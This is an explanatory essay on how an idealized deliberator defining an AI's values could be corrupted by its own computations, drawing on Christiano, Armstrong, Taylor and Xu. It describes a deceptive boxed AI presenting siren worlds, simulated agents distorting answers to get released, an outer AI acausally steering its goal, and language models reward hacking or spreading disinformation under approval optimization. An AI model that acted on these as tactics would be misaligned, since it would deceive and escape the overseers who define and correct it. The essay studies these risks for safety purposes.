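# How an idealized deliberator could be manipulated by the results of its own computations

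## The deliberator, the computer and what counts as manipulation

An idealized deliberator is a hypothetical person whose conclusions, after long reflection under good conditions, set the standard for what someone values. Philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, you may want something now that you would stop wanting if you knew more or had thought for longer. Nobody can write human values down in full, so some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a machine pursue whatever a particular human would conclude after reflecting for a very long time with very powerful computers. If a result that human reads from the computers misleads them or takes control of their judgement, it also corrupts the definition of what the machine should value. This can happen even when nobody intended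 an attack.

### Defining values by reflection

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a possible world is how good the writer would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The writer defines utility indirectly because, although some function from possible worlds to numbers probably describes a person's preferences, it is unlikely to be simple, and the person certainly does not know it.

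According to the essay *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, designers who write the values in directly would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the machine might meet until the end of the universe. Some are already known, such as how to treat agents who can copy themselves, but nobody can list the ones they have missed. Delegating the philosophy to a hypothetical thinker avoids the need for such a list. The essay describes this as risky too, because it is hard to test or debug a process that one does not understand.

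In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a version with a simulated human and an unlimited computer. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

The drawback of delegation is that the deliberator's conclusion defines the machine's target, so a machine that follows the definition faithfully will pursue that conclusion even if something has fooled the deliberator. A second thermometer can expose an error in the first because the air has a temperature whatever either one reads, but the definition gives the machine no independent way to check the deliberator's conclusion.

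### The query loop

Christiano describes the working arrangement most concretely in *Implementing our considered judgment*. The deliberator gets a question as a file of at most one gigabyte on a computer. They have a few days to answer it and may write programs, run experiments, talk to a friend, or ask further questions of an oracle that replies immediately. At the end, they save the answer as a second file.

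In this version, the oracle answers any question as the same person would have after the same few days if they had started from that question instead. Christiano writes J for the oracle and R[J] for the answers the person gives with J's help. The oracle reflects the person's considered judgement when J = R[J], meaning another round of reflection changes nothing. If answers can be random, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one such J. Other proposals give the deliberator an unlimited computer, a hypothetical machine that finishes any halting program however long it takes. A query is anything the deliberator asks a computer, a predictor or a copy of themselves to work out.

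Suppose the deliberator is deciding whether people in a good future should be free to erase their memories of grief, and leans towards yes. To be fair to the other side, they use the unlimited computer to run a program that goes through every possible text of 1,000 characters, estimates how convincing they would find each one as a case against erasure, and prints the most convincing one. The deliberator reads the text, cannot rebut it, and writes "no" in the answer file. From then on, a machine built on this definition treats erasure as bad.

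The deliberator needs this equipment because a person working alone would run out of time and miss most of the relevant considerations. Christiano's simplest illustration is chess. To learn whether White wins from some position, the deliberator asks the same question about each position one move later, and can work out the answer if those answers are correct. Exhaustive search is even more powerful, because it lets the deliberator find the best design or theory if they can reliably tell which of two is better. The deliberator can also ask which methods to use and what they have overlooked.

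Christiano grants that a four-year-old with the same oracle would have nothing better to offer on political economy than a first reaction. The hope is that adults are past some threshold, in that they know to ask how to approach a question and can understand the answer within a few days. If no such threshold exists, the four-year-old's failure is strong evidence that the adult will fail too, though Christiano still expects the adult's considered judgement to be much wiser than their current judgement.

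### Where a harmful result comes from

The search for a case against erasure involved no malicious agent. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows 27¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, or roughly 10¹⁴³¹, and the program discarded all but one of them. A search's selection pressure can be measured by the number of candidates it discards for each one it keeps. Someone who picks the more convincing of two essays applies very little pressure and will often end up with the better-argued one. A search that keeps one text out of 10¹⁴³¹ selects the text with the greatest effect on this particular reader, and truth helps a text only as far as it adds to that effect. Christiano concedes that a brute-force search may find a very persuasive but inaccurate text.

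In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong gives an example of selection without an agent. An unconstrained search through all possible future worlds would at some point find a siren world, which looks irresistibly good on inspection but hides terrible features.

The requirement that J = R[J] can also select for bad answers, even if no one writes a search. Christiano imagines an answer V, a kind of virus, that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. If every question receives V, the equation holds but the oracle is worthless. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and perhaps no text has such power. Weaker versions, in which a bad answer spreads imperfectly through related questions, are more plausible when questions depend on one another in circles.

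A query can also create a new agent. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor describes an agent that wants a rocket to Neptune and simulates an alien civilization to get a design. The rocket it receives reaches Neptune but carries robots working for the aliens.

In Taylor's toy model of the case, a rocket design is a string of bits, and it works if a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, turns it into a string starting with 100 zeros. Finding such a design by trial would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, while checking one takes a single step. The aliens know working designs and send a treacherous one. The agent accepts it because it prefers a treacherous rocket that flies to no rocket. The aliens haven't lied, and their only advantage is knowing something the agent can verify but cannot find. If the agent could see everything the aliens see, it would ignore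 their message and choose for itself. Taylor finds it strange that an ideal agent should lack facts that its own simulation has already computed, but this is normal for a human who reads only the last line of a program's output.

A predictor can include agents in its computations even if nobody asked for them. In Mark Xu's example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, someone uses a very general predictor to guess what a human will type next, and part of the prediction comes from a hypothetical universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and alter the result to suit themselves. A malign hypothesis is a program like this, containing agents who shape its predictions to influence whoever relies on them.

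These differences affect which precautions work. A deliberator can decide never to simulate a civilization and can keep its searches small, but neither precaution removes agents from a predictor whose hypotheses included them before anyone queried it. The cases can also overlap. A search over the outputs of all short programs will run some programs that contain civilizations, even if the deliberator didn't intend to simulate any.

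### The universal prior

Xu's example relies on a particular way of assigning probabilities, the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised. A prior is an assignment of probability to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. In the universal prior the hypotheses are computer programs, and the data are a string of bits x. Fix a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of program p in bits. Then

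M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print an output beginning with x. (To avoid double counting, a program drops out of the sum if some shorter initial part of it already does the job.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added; a small correction makes the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one.

Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1024 and 2⁻¹³ = 1/8192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter. If the shorter program prints 0 next and the longer prints 1, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. If the next bit is then 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data and the longer one has all the weight. The number of programs matters as well as their length, since eight 13-bit programs that made the same prediction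 would together weigh as much as the 10-bit one.

The formula weights programs by length, regardless of running time. A short program that computes the whole history of a universe before printing anything can therefore outweigh a longer one that prints the same bits in a second. This allows the calculation to include hypotheses in which the universe has inhabitants.

No algorithm can compute M exactly. A program that has run for a million years without printing anything may still print x tomorrow, and no general method can tell whether it will. Even an unlimited computer could not compute M exactly, because it finishes only the programs that halt. It could run every program up to some enormous length for an enormous number of steps and get a lower bound on M, but it would not know how far the bound is below the true value. The same limit applies to any reasoners inside the programs. *Am I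 confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they cannot strictly use the prior or simulate anyone who does.

The prior also depends on the choice of U. On another universal machine, the two programs above might have lengths of 13 and 10 bits, which would reverse the odds. Between any two universal machines, the length of the shortest program for a string differs by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, and predictors built on the two machines almost surely converge as data accumulate. But the constant can be large, and a difference of 20 bits changes a program's weight by a factor of about a million, which matters a lot if the deliberator has to act on limited data.

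### Persuasion and manipulation

If no result could change the deliberator's mind, the computer would be useless to them, so the proposals need to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Christiano has suggested a test that doesn't depend on whether anyone meant harm. If you learn in advance that you will hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly, knowing the source, and come away believing X, you might as well believe X now. On this view, an evaluation has gone wrong if you would not think you should have been persuaded once you fully understood how you had evaluated the argument. Manipulation is then a change in the deliberator's conclusions that they would reject if they fully understood how it came about.

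Two equally enormous searches might produce a ten-line proof and the winning text against memory erasure. Learning how the computer found the proof gives the deliberator no reason to doubt it, because each line can still be checked. But if the deliberator learned that the text worked by leaving out one consideration and calling up a private memory of their own at the right moment, they would probably take back their "no". The test is about how the text produced the belief, and a vast search is only a reason to suspect that it may have done so in a bad way. Oddly, Taylor's treacherous rocket passes the test because the agent in the toy model knows what it is getting and would accept it again, so a result can do harm without manipulating anybody.

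"Attack" is a broader term for any input that makes the deliberator stop reasoning or cooperating as intended, whether or not anyone designed it. A string of characters that sets off a panic is an attack even if it contains no argument. Boredom, madness and slow value drift can also ruin a long reflection, but they would threaten even a deliberator who never ran a query.

The test leaves open, among other things, who should apply it. Suppose a query returns a description of a hermit's life in which every sentence is accurate, and the deliberator stops caring about other people's company after reading it. They would have called this change a corruption beforehand, but now they call it an insight, and they may still do so when given a complete account of their own psychology. If the disagreement were about a fact, we could ask which judgment is right. But if the deliberator's reflection is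 supposed to settle what is valuable, there is no further standard for deciding between the two judgments, and someone has to choose one of them before the test can give a result.

Full understanding also causes trouble, because no human can hold in mind everything that happened in their brain while they read a page. In practice the deliberator would examine a summary, which might also persuade them for bad reasons. Christiano considers the extreme case, in which an argument is convincing, the record of its evaluation is also convincing, and so on at every level above. This kind of checking would never expose such an argument. Christiano finds it very hard to construct a plausible example that is plainly wrong, and is unsure whether an argument that passed every check should be called manipulative. That seems a fair reply for arguments with checkable steps, but it is weaker for the hermit's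 case, where no step was false.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano is optimistic about catching manipulation when it happens, because a deliberator with such resources can scrutinize their own reasoning in extreme detail with little effort. The essay compares the task to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether the step that corrects errors removes more than it introduces. Repeated checking eliminates errors if the person is careful enough but multiplies them if the person is slightly less careful, and nobody has measured whether people are careful enough. If scrutiny fails, Christiano would restrict the deliberator to well-founded sets of queries, in which no answer depends on itself. This would rule out the virus V but still allow a single exhaustive search for a convincing text.

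## A simulated human with an unlimited computer: Christiano's 2012 proposal

Christiano published his formalization of indirect normativity on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. The deliberator in it is a simulated person at a computer terminal, and everything they learn comes from programs they write and run on an unlimited computer. They have no oracle that answers as they would after more thought. Christiano saw the proposal partly as a way for people facing a possible catastrophe to concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. He also thought the definition was precise enough for critics to make their objections concrete. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the proposal's feasibility as a research topic.

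### H, T and U

The definition starts with H, a mathematical model of one particular person's brain. The designers would record data about the brain, for instance by neuroimaging, and define H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. No one has to carry out the search, because a definition can refer to the result of a calculation that nobody performs. (If the search favours short models, it relies on something like the universal prior, and a malign hypothesis could take the person's place before the deliberation begins.)

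T is the computing environment. It could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or an exact specification of the programming language Python running with unlimited memory. H uses T for as long as the deliberation takes, and the process then returns a number, U, say between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

We can picture the deliberation as a series of rounds. In round t, the terminal shows text xₜ, the model responds with yₜ = H(x₁, …, xₜ), and T processes this response to produce the next text, xₜ₊₁. Each response depends on everything the terminal has shown so far, so a misleading result in round 5 is still part of the input in round 5 million.

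An early reader worried that specifying T might be as hard as building a safe question-answering AI, because T would have to explain things to the human deliberator without altering that person to make the explaining easier. Christiano replied that T only has to run simple programs exactly as written. If so, T contains no intelligence that could want to alter the deliberator, and any manipulation has to come from a program the deliberator chose to run. The proposal therefore relies on the deliberator learning to build safe programs before running a dangerous one.

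### Pursuing a number that nobody can compute

No real machine could run H and T to the end, but the AI doesn't need to. You can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without working out the moves. Similarly, an AI that knows how people feel about torture can conclude that the deliberator would return a low number for a future full of it. Such an AI could start on weak hardware and improve its estimates as it learned more.

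It is less obvious how an action could change U. The definition of U takes no description of the actual world as input, so U is a fixed number, like the millionth digit of pi. Christiano expected the deliberator to simulate the AI, look at what it does and return a higher number if they approve. The real AI and the simulated one carry out the same calculation, so when the real AI decides to protect a hospital, it also determines what the deliberator will see its copy do. Decision theorists call this influence acausal because no signal passes from the AI to the deliberator. Christiano had doubts about whether particular decision theories would lead an AI to draw the right inferences here.

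The AI also has to form a working idea of the person from brain data, and one critic showed how much this assumes by changing the definition slightly. The critic replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and had the definition begin with a brute-force search for the data that match it. If the hash is long enough, the search returns the original data, so H and U stay the same. People would still expect torture to lower U, but an AI that could not break the hash could not work this out from the definition alone.

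Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The critic objected that an early AI might lack the computing power to form a usable model of a human, and that people could not answer its questions in terms it could use because they have no formal definition of torture to give it. Such an AI might try to run as much of the calculation as it could, using up resources that living people need. This would be a disaster even if the deliberator's reflection went perfectly.

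### The first things the deliberator would build

A person locked in a box for life and told to decide whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. One objection to Christiano's proposal was that a simulation of that person's brain would do the same. Christiano replied that a deliberator with unlimited computing power would begin by making themselves an extremely pleasant place to work. They would also create a community of emulations of themselves (programs that reproduce their brain's behaviour), emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

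To build the workplace, the deliberator has to run programs whose output becomes everything they see and hear. If they design a room by hand and adjust the lighting until they like it, they apply very little selection pressure. If they ask the computer to search all possible rooms for the one they would rate most highly, they may get a room they never want to leave. Even the hand-built version has risks. One critic compared its possible effect on the deliberator's character to the effect of an untested psychedelic drug. Another scenario begins with an attractive simulated companion and ends with the deliberator putting off the work indefinitely, with nobody else there to notice. If the first program changes the deliberator's preferences, they will judge the second by the changed preferences, so small differences in the early choices could lead to very different conclusions.

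Copies of the deliberator are probably the safest colleagues, because the definition of H already picks out a suitable program, but a text that fools the original will usually fool the copies too. Other people are harder to obtain because the deliberator has no brain scans of their friends. They might describe a friend from memory and search for a program that fits the description, but a program can fit everything they remember and still not be the friend. If they keep the candidate that seems most like the friend, they are also selecting for the ability to seem like the friend. An impostor chosen this way could talk with the deliberator for years, which would give it more opportunities to manipulate them than a page of text would.

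Reconstructing people from a simulated Earth relies less on memory, but it requires a search through physical laws and starting conditions for a history that matches the one the deliberator knows. They then have to look inside the result. It would contain billions of people they know nothing about, some of whom might be building AI systems of their own, and a few might work out that someone was watching and try to send a message. (A search for the best such world, rather than the most accurate one, would also turn up siren worlds.)

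One critic thought it was far too hard for one person to organize a productive society while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. The deliberator has as much time as they like, which helps with problems they know about but can make undetected drift worse.

The situation itself may also change the simulated person before any program returns a result. Real computers are limited, so a person who finds an unlimited one can infer that they are hypothetical. Christiano said this discovery would change his own views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals.

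### Running a hostile agent by accident

The 2012 post *Computation Hazards* defines a computation hazard as a large harm that can come merely from doing a vast amount of computing. Large computations tend to run many different algorithms, and many algorithms are dangerous, so larger computations are riskier, other things being equal. In the post's example, someone tests a supercomputer with a program that tries every possible strategy for a game. If the game's rules can express any computation, the program will eventually run every algorithm, including simulations of people and of hostile agents. Similarly, someone who evolves programs by trial and error finds out what each one does only after running it.

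Some programs are much more likely than others to contain agents. A program that answers questions about the world may have to simulate agents, because the world has agents in it or because an agent is good at finding answers. *Computation Hazards* describes how such an agent might escape. It could work out from earlier questions what the outside world is like and how the questioners think, then distort the answers so that the questioners release it. In Christiano's proposal, the agent could influence what the real AI pursues without controlling any hardware. The deliberator would only have to believe a distorted answer and change the final number because of it.

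One reader of *Computation Hazards* thought the first kind of hazard was hardly worth discussing. The computers that fit on an ordinary chess or Go board are trivial, and the reader doubted that even a galaxy turned into computing hardware could carry out 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps by brute force. The post's author agreed that running most algorithms was unrealistic. But these physical limits don't apply to Christiano's deliberator, who could write a few lines of code to run every program of up to 1,000 bits (about 10³⁰¹ programs) for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps each. The same reader suspected that any dangerous programs would be short but run for an extremely long time. Practical approximations avoid such programs, but the deliberator's unlimited computer could run them to the end.

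The simplest precaution is to run only small computations, but this gives up most of the benefit of an unlimited computer. Another is to check programs before running them. *Computation Hazards* suggests rejecting any program that contains a structure matching the human genome, and estimating how many humans would still be alive a year after someone followed a program's advice. The genome test would miss a program containing an alien or an AI, and the population estimate would miss one that changed the deliberator's mind without directly harming anyone.

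A nonperson predicate is a stricter test. It clears a program only if the program is definitely not a person, and it may also reject harmless programs. It could easily clear a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100. For more complicated programs, the test might have to run part of the program or build a model of a person for comparison, and so create the person it was meant to detect. The post describes a similar danger in investigating whether an agent is friendly, since the investigation might give the agent a chance to escape. A deliberator who reads a detailed report on an agent's plans is already exposed to the agent. They would be safer starting with programs they can understand line by line, such as proof checkers, and putting off larger simulations, but then they would have to do much of the early thinking alone.

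### Whether the AI could influence its own goal

The outer AI, the real one trying to raise U, is a special case of a hostile agent because it has a direct interest in what the deliberator decides. One critic of the proposal feared that the outer AI would use acausal influence to get a goal that was easy to satisfy.

Suppose the deliberator is choosing between two definitions of a good future. The strict definition gives the best future the AI could bring about a score of 0.6, while the lax one gives almost any future a score of 1. The AI would gain 0.4 if the deliberator chose the lax definition. The AI cannot send the deliberator a message, but the deliberator may try to predict what it would do under each definition. If the AI would wreck the world under the strict definition and run it tolerably under the lax one, a deliberator who predicts this correctly has a reason to choose the lax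 one. The AI then gets the lax definition without wrecking anything. The critic came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever sort of object the deliberator returns.

Another participant replied that the outer AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. They called this a reverse AI-box problem, because the deliberator has to stop an AI from getting into a sealed computer rather than out of one. The program should therefore take no input and return its result blindly. On this view, the objection adds no new problem, because the deliberator should avoid running the outer AI inside the calculation just as they should avoid running any other hostile AI.

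The no-input rule does not fit easily with a U that is a single number. If nothing in the calculation depends on what the AI does, U might come out as 0.7 in every case, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The rule makes more sense if the deliberator first defines a good outcome without consulting the AI, and the AI's behaviour matters only when someone applies that definition. The rule's defender drew a similar distinction, saying that the AI should control how high the value is but not the researchers who prepare the definition.

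In Christiano's view, the deliberator eventually lets the AI in, once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. The simulated people can watch the AI as it reasons about them, and take this into account when deciding what number to return. He hoped they could steer its behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent. Another participant took him to mean that keeping the AI out was a safety rule the simulated researchers could drop once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

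This would give the deliberator far more control than a blind definition, and they could see how an AI exploits a bad definition before committing to it. But they would be reading the thoughts of an agent whose score depends on how its readers react. They would also have to judge for themselves when they are ready to let it in, and an earlier query may have corrupted that judgement. They could write a test of readiness before running anything, but that is when they would know least about what it should contain.

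Keeping the AI's code out of the calculation would not completely remove the AI's influence. The deliberator may know that an AI will optimize whatever definition they return, and any sensible person would ask how the AI might respond to a definition before choosing one. The AI would have less influence this way than through a full simulation, because someone reasoning in general terms cannot predict a specific threat in much detail. A deliberator could also refuse to bargain with anyone, real or imagined, until they understood bargaining better. Defenders of the approach point out that the deliberator can notice any problem that we can notice now. That is a good reply for dangers the deliberator can study safely, but it does not help if thinking about a danger exposes them to it.

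The arrangement can also work as a trade. The AI can act in our world but cares only about a number set by the simulated people, who care about our world but cannot act in it. If things go well, the AI gives us a good world and they give it a high number. One objection is that they might ask for the wrong thing. If they became convinced that self-interest was the right morality, they could have the AI look after them instead of living people, and this would not be a mistake under the definition.

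### Limits on running time

If the deliberator runs a program that never halts, the terminal may never respond again. The process would then not return a number, and the AI would have no usable goal. Christiano wanted to make such an accident unlikely, but he thought a complete safeguard would run into problems of self-reference.

A reader asked why the deliberator couldn't kill the program and start again, as people do on ordinary computers. Christiano agreed that T could include such a safety net, which might stop anything that ran for more than a million years. He did not want to rely on it permanently, because the deliberator should eventually be able to run subroutines that take any number of steps, and a limit of N steps on every program prevents this.

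The cap was a protection against accidents, but it would also limit manipulation. If T carries out 10¹⁸ steps a second, it completes about 3 × 10³¹ steps in a million years. Even if scoring each text took only one step, T could search all texts of a given length only for lengths up to about 22 characters, so it could not search all texts of 1,000 characters for the most convincing one. The deliberator could split that search into instalments and save the results, but if they had to start each instalment by hand, they would need to do so about 10¹⁴⁰⁰ times. But cleverer methods than blind search can find persuasive texts in far fewer steps, and a million years is long enough to run many dangerous programs. The cap would stop only the most extreme selection, and removing it, as Christiano wished to do, would make that selection possible again.

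One reader suggested keeping the cap and giving T a halting oracle, an instruction that reports in a single step whether a given program ever halts. The deliberator could then learn about very long computations without waiting for them. This would make U harder for the outer AI to reason about, but the reader thought the added difficulty was small compared with what the proposal already required.

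A halting oracle would undo most of the cap's protection against manipulation. To find the most convincing text of 1,000 characters, the deliberator could write a program that searches all such texts and halts only if the most convincing one is in the first half of the list. After one call to the oracle, they know which half to keep and can repeat the procedure on it. Since 27¹⁰⁰⁰ is a little less than 2⁴⁷⁵⁵, they need at most 4,755 calls to find the text. Under the cap, these would count as 4,755 steps plus some bookkeeping, although the selection pressure is the same as in the full search. The deliberator could also use the oracle to calculate the universal prior to any desired accuracy, including the contributions of any malign hypotheses.

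The oracle would also not remove every risk of hanging the terminal, because it can cover only ordinary programs. If it also covered programs that use the oracle, someone could write a program that calls the oracle to predict whether the program itself will halt, then does the opposite. The oracle could not give a correct answer for that program. Programs that call the oracle can therefore still run for ever without warning, and the deliberator would need the cap, or a good deal of care, when running them.

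### Refusing to simulate terrible worlds

Any accurate simulation of Earth includes its wars and famines, and a search through many possible worlds would include some much worse than Earth. Another of Christiano's critics argued that no moral person would create or watch such worlds, so the deliberator would refuse to recreate Earth by brute force. The suffering is hypothetical for us, since nobody performs the calculation, but the deliberator has to decide whether to run the simulation.

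*Computation Hazards* partly sides with the deliberator, holding that a sufficiently precise simulation of a person is a person, who may suffer while the program runs and will probably die when it ends. One commenter on the post was unsure and compared a simulation to a window onto another world. If that world exists anyway, opening or closing the curtains doesn't change how much suffering there is. The comparison depends on the contentious assumption that every possible world exists in some sense.

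A deliberator who shares the critic's scruples can still work with copies of themselves, who can agree to take part, but will lack the knowledge and variety of other people. The deliberator could run some large simulations with a clear conscience if they had a reliable nonperson predicate, but they don't start with one. If they decide that hypothetical people don't matter, they can run whatever they like, but they will have reached a convenient conclusion under pressure, and that conclusion may affect how they later judge possible futures.

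The inhabitants of a simulated world would also have good reason to appeal to whoever was watching. One of them might beg the deliberator not to switch the simulation off. Even if the message were entirely true, it would be an attack, because the deliberator might spend the rest of their time keeping that world running and never return a number.

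## Searching all possible worlds for a good one: siren worlds

A deliberator with an unlimited computer might try to avoid most of the philosophical work of deciding what makes a future good by having the computer go through every possible future and return the one they like best on inspection. Stuart Armstrong argued against this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (April 2014), and he credits Christiano's 2012 proposal with inspiring the idea. Christiano pointed out in the comments that his proposal uses brute-force search only to find descriptions of physics and of human brains, not to look for good worlds. But the proposal would still let the deliberator write such a search, and Armstrong replied that the problem applied to optimization in general.

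### From an evil designer to a search without one

The argument starts with a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this from its makers. They have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and show each one to a human inspector, along with a plan to bring it about. If the inspector approves a world, the plan produces exactly that world. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show.

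A deceptive AI would show the inspector a siren world, which is designed to look good while hiding its suffering. If human minds can be hacked crudely, for instance by a series of coloured flashes, the world would be full of those flashes. Armstrong thought he might fall for something slower. In his example, the world looks complicated and frightening at first, with a hint of something more behind it. As the inspector digs deeper, they find confirmation of ideas about a worthwhile life that they had never put into words, and each doubt they raise leads to further confirmation. They could keep looking for years, feeling wiser all the time, and never find the suffering, because it is hidden at a level of complexity no human mind can reach.

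The AI can do this because the inspection is much simpler than the world. Armstrong uses "inspection criteria" to mean everything the inspector uses to judge a world, including their values, their yardsticks and any clever tests for finding out what is really going on. A universe has plenty of room for horrors that these criteria miss. Perfect criteria would miss nothing, but anyone who had them would already have solved the problem of saying what is valuable.

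If the AI could have designed a siren world, that world is one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them will reach it even without the AI. The argument needed the AI only to show that such worlds exist.

### Worlds that only look good

Good worlds should greatly outnumber siren worlds, since it is presumably easier to make people happy than to torture them and hide it. Armstrong agrees that siren worlds are rare, but a search for the highest score will still select one if it outscores every good world.

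Armstrong also expects many of the highest-ranked worlds to be what he calls marketing worlds, which score well because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. They contain no deliberate evil. If they are bad, it is because real liberty or happiness was sacrificed wherever it conflicted with the appearance of it. People in a good world don't keep announcing that they are happy in case a hypothetical observer is watching. He asks us to imagine two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a scale they both know. One has a population of happy, independent people whom it does not compel, and it will probably lose to the other, which has human-like puppets that it controls in ways no observer can detect.

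Several readers doubted that marketing worlds would be bad. One argued that the things people value tend to occur together. A designer who asks for a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without mentioning aerodynamics, and a society with the best education and the fairest distribution of wealth would probably have little crime. Another reader pointed out that the inspector's score is our best estimate of real value. The highest-scoring world may not be the most valuable, but that doesn't by itself make it worse than a random world with a lower score. Armstrong answered that resources are finite, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

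Suppose a world's score is G + A, where G is its real value and A is appeal that has nothing to do with value. If G and A are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of any extra score comes from G, and searching harder keeps finding better worlds. But if extreme values of A are far more common than extreme values of G, the very highest scores come almost entirely from A. On average, the winner is then only as good as a world drawn at random, and most possible worlds presumably contain nobody. A world with a moderately high score would be a better choice. If appeal also uses up resources that real value needs, the winner can be even worse than a random draw. So the second reader is right that a mismatch between the two peaks proves little by itself. The dispute depends on how extreme A can get, and it can get very extreme if some sights really can override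 a person's judgement.

Experiments with language models have found that optimizing for approval can fail to improve quality and can make models less truthful. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model judged 16 attempts at each of a set of coding problems, and the researchers ran hidden tests on the attempt it rated highest. Compared with taking a single attempt, this raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to about 88%, but the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to win over simulated audiences. A 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise found that rewarding a model only for changing beliefs made its behaviour substantially worse,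 because the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. The judges and audiences in the first two experiments were models rather than people, and an idealized deliberator would search far more than 16 candidates.

### How the danger grows with the search

Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate world in 10⁶ is good and passes inspection. One in 10¹² is a siren world, which also passes and scores higher than any good world. All others fail.

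If the deliberator draws 10⁷ candidates at random and takes the best, they can expect about ten good worlds. The chance of finding none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance that the sample includes a siren world is about 10⁷/10¹² = 10⁻⁵. If they draw 10¹³ candidates, they can expect about ten siren worlds, and the chance of avoiding all of them is about 1 in 22,000. The search will then almost certainly return a siren world, even though the sample contains about ten million good worlds.

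Suppose they draw the same 10¹³ candidates but choose at random among those that pass. With about ten siren worlds among ten million good ones, they pick a siren world about once in a million times. This figure stays the same however many candidates they draw, because a larger sample contains more of both kinds in the same proportion.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on n and on how often the model produces it.

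Adding checks makes a search less likely to return a siren world, but searching more candidates can cancel the gain. Suppose an automated filter catches 999 of every 1,000 siren worlds and lets every good world through. The siren worlds that pass would make up one in 10¹⁵ candidates, so a search of 10¹³ would have about a 1% chance of meeting one. A search of 10¹⁶ would still almost certainly return a siren world, and an exhaustive search would do so unless the filter caught every one. Armstrong describes a search with a summary, a deeper automated check and a brief human look at the end. It selects for worlds that pass the summary and the check and seduce the inspector.

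One reader suggested requiring the designs in an open format, so that inspectors or other AIs could tell whether the inhabitants were puppets. This would catch some bad worlds, but the winning world would have passed this test as well as the others. Similarly, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier researchers showed that scoring a language model's answers with several models instead of one reduces the exploitation of errors in the scores but does not eliminate it.

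### Settling for a good enough world

Armstrong's main remedy is satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. The deliberator sets a standard such as "yeah, that's pretty cool" and chooses at random among the worlds that meet it. Siren and marketing worlds meet the standard too, but ordinary acceptable worlds outnumber them.

The deliberator's standard has to stay modest, because as it rises, fewer good worlds meet it while the siren worlds still do. In the example, if only one candidate in 10⁹ is both good and good enough to qualify, the risk of choosing a siren world rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If only one in 10¹² is, the deliberator is as likely to choose a siren world as a good one. One reader found it counterintuitive that asking for a better world makes a horrific one more likely.

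Even a one-in-a-million risk of choosing a siren world may be too high. Armstrong stresses that a large universe can contain a tremendous amount of suffering. If a siren world is a billion times as bad as an ordinary good world is good, then a one-in-a-million chance of getting it carries an expected loss of a thousand times the good world's value.

A reader, Lumifer, suggested stopping at the first acceptable world. In the example, this takes about a million inspections on average and carries the same risk as choosing at random from the acceptable worlds. Armstrong thought it better than his own suggestion of taking the best of a small sample. A sample of a thousand random worlds would hardly ever include a siren world, but in the example it would include a good one only about 0.1% of the time. He guessed that a real search would need at least a trillion worlds to find good ones.

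Choosing the size of a search requires knowing where more searching starts to do harm, and researchers can find this out only if they can measure real quality separately from the score they are optimizing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers optimized against one learned score and used another as the standard of true quality. Quality rose and then fell while the first score kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a method that finds the number of samples at which true reward peaks. But the deliberator's own judgement is supposed to be the standard, so the deliberator has no separate measure to tune the search against.

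Armstrong's other suggestion is to search only over decisions that people could really make. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy a certain stock or support a certain charity, lead to 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible futures. These are much more likely to include an acceptable world than the same number of random worlds, because the deliberator has picked choices that matter. They are also too few to be likely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the choices switches on an AI that is itself optimizing for the inspector's approval. Armstrong calls this proviso "absolutely crucial". If one of the choices does switch on such an AI, it will be at work in half of the futures, nearly 17 million.

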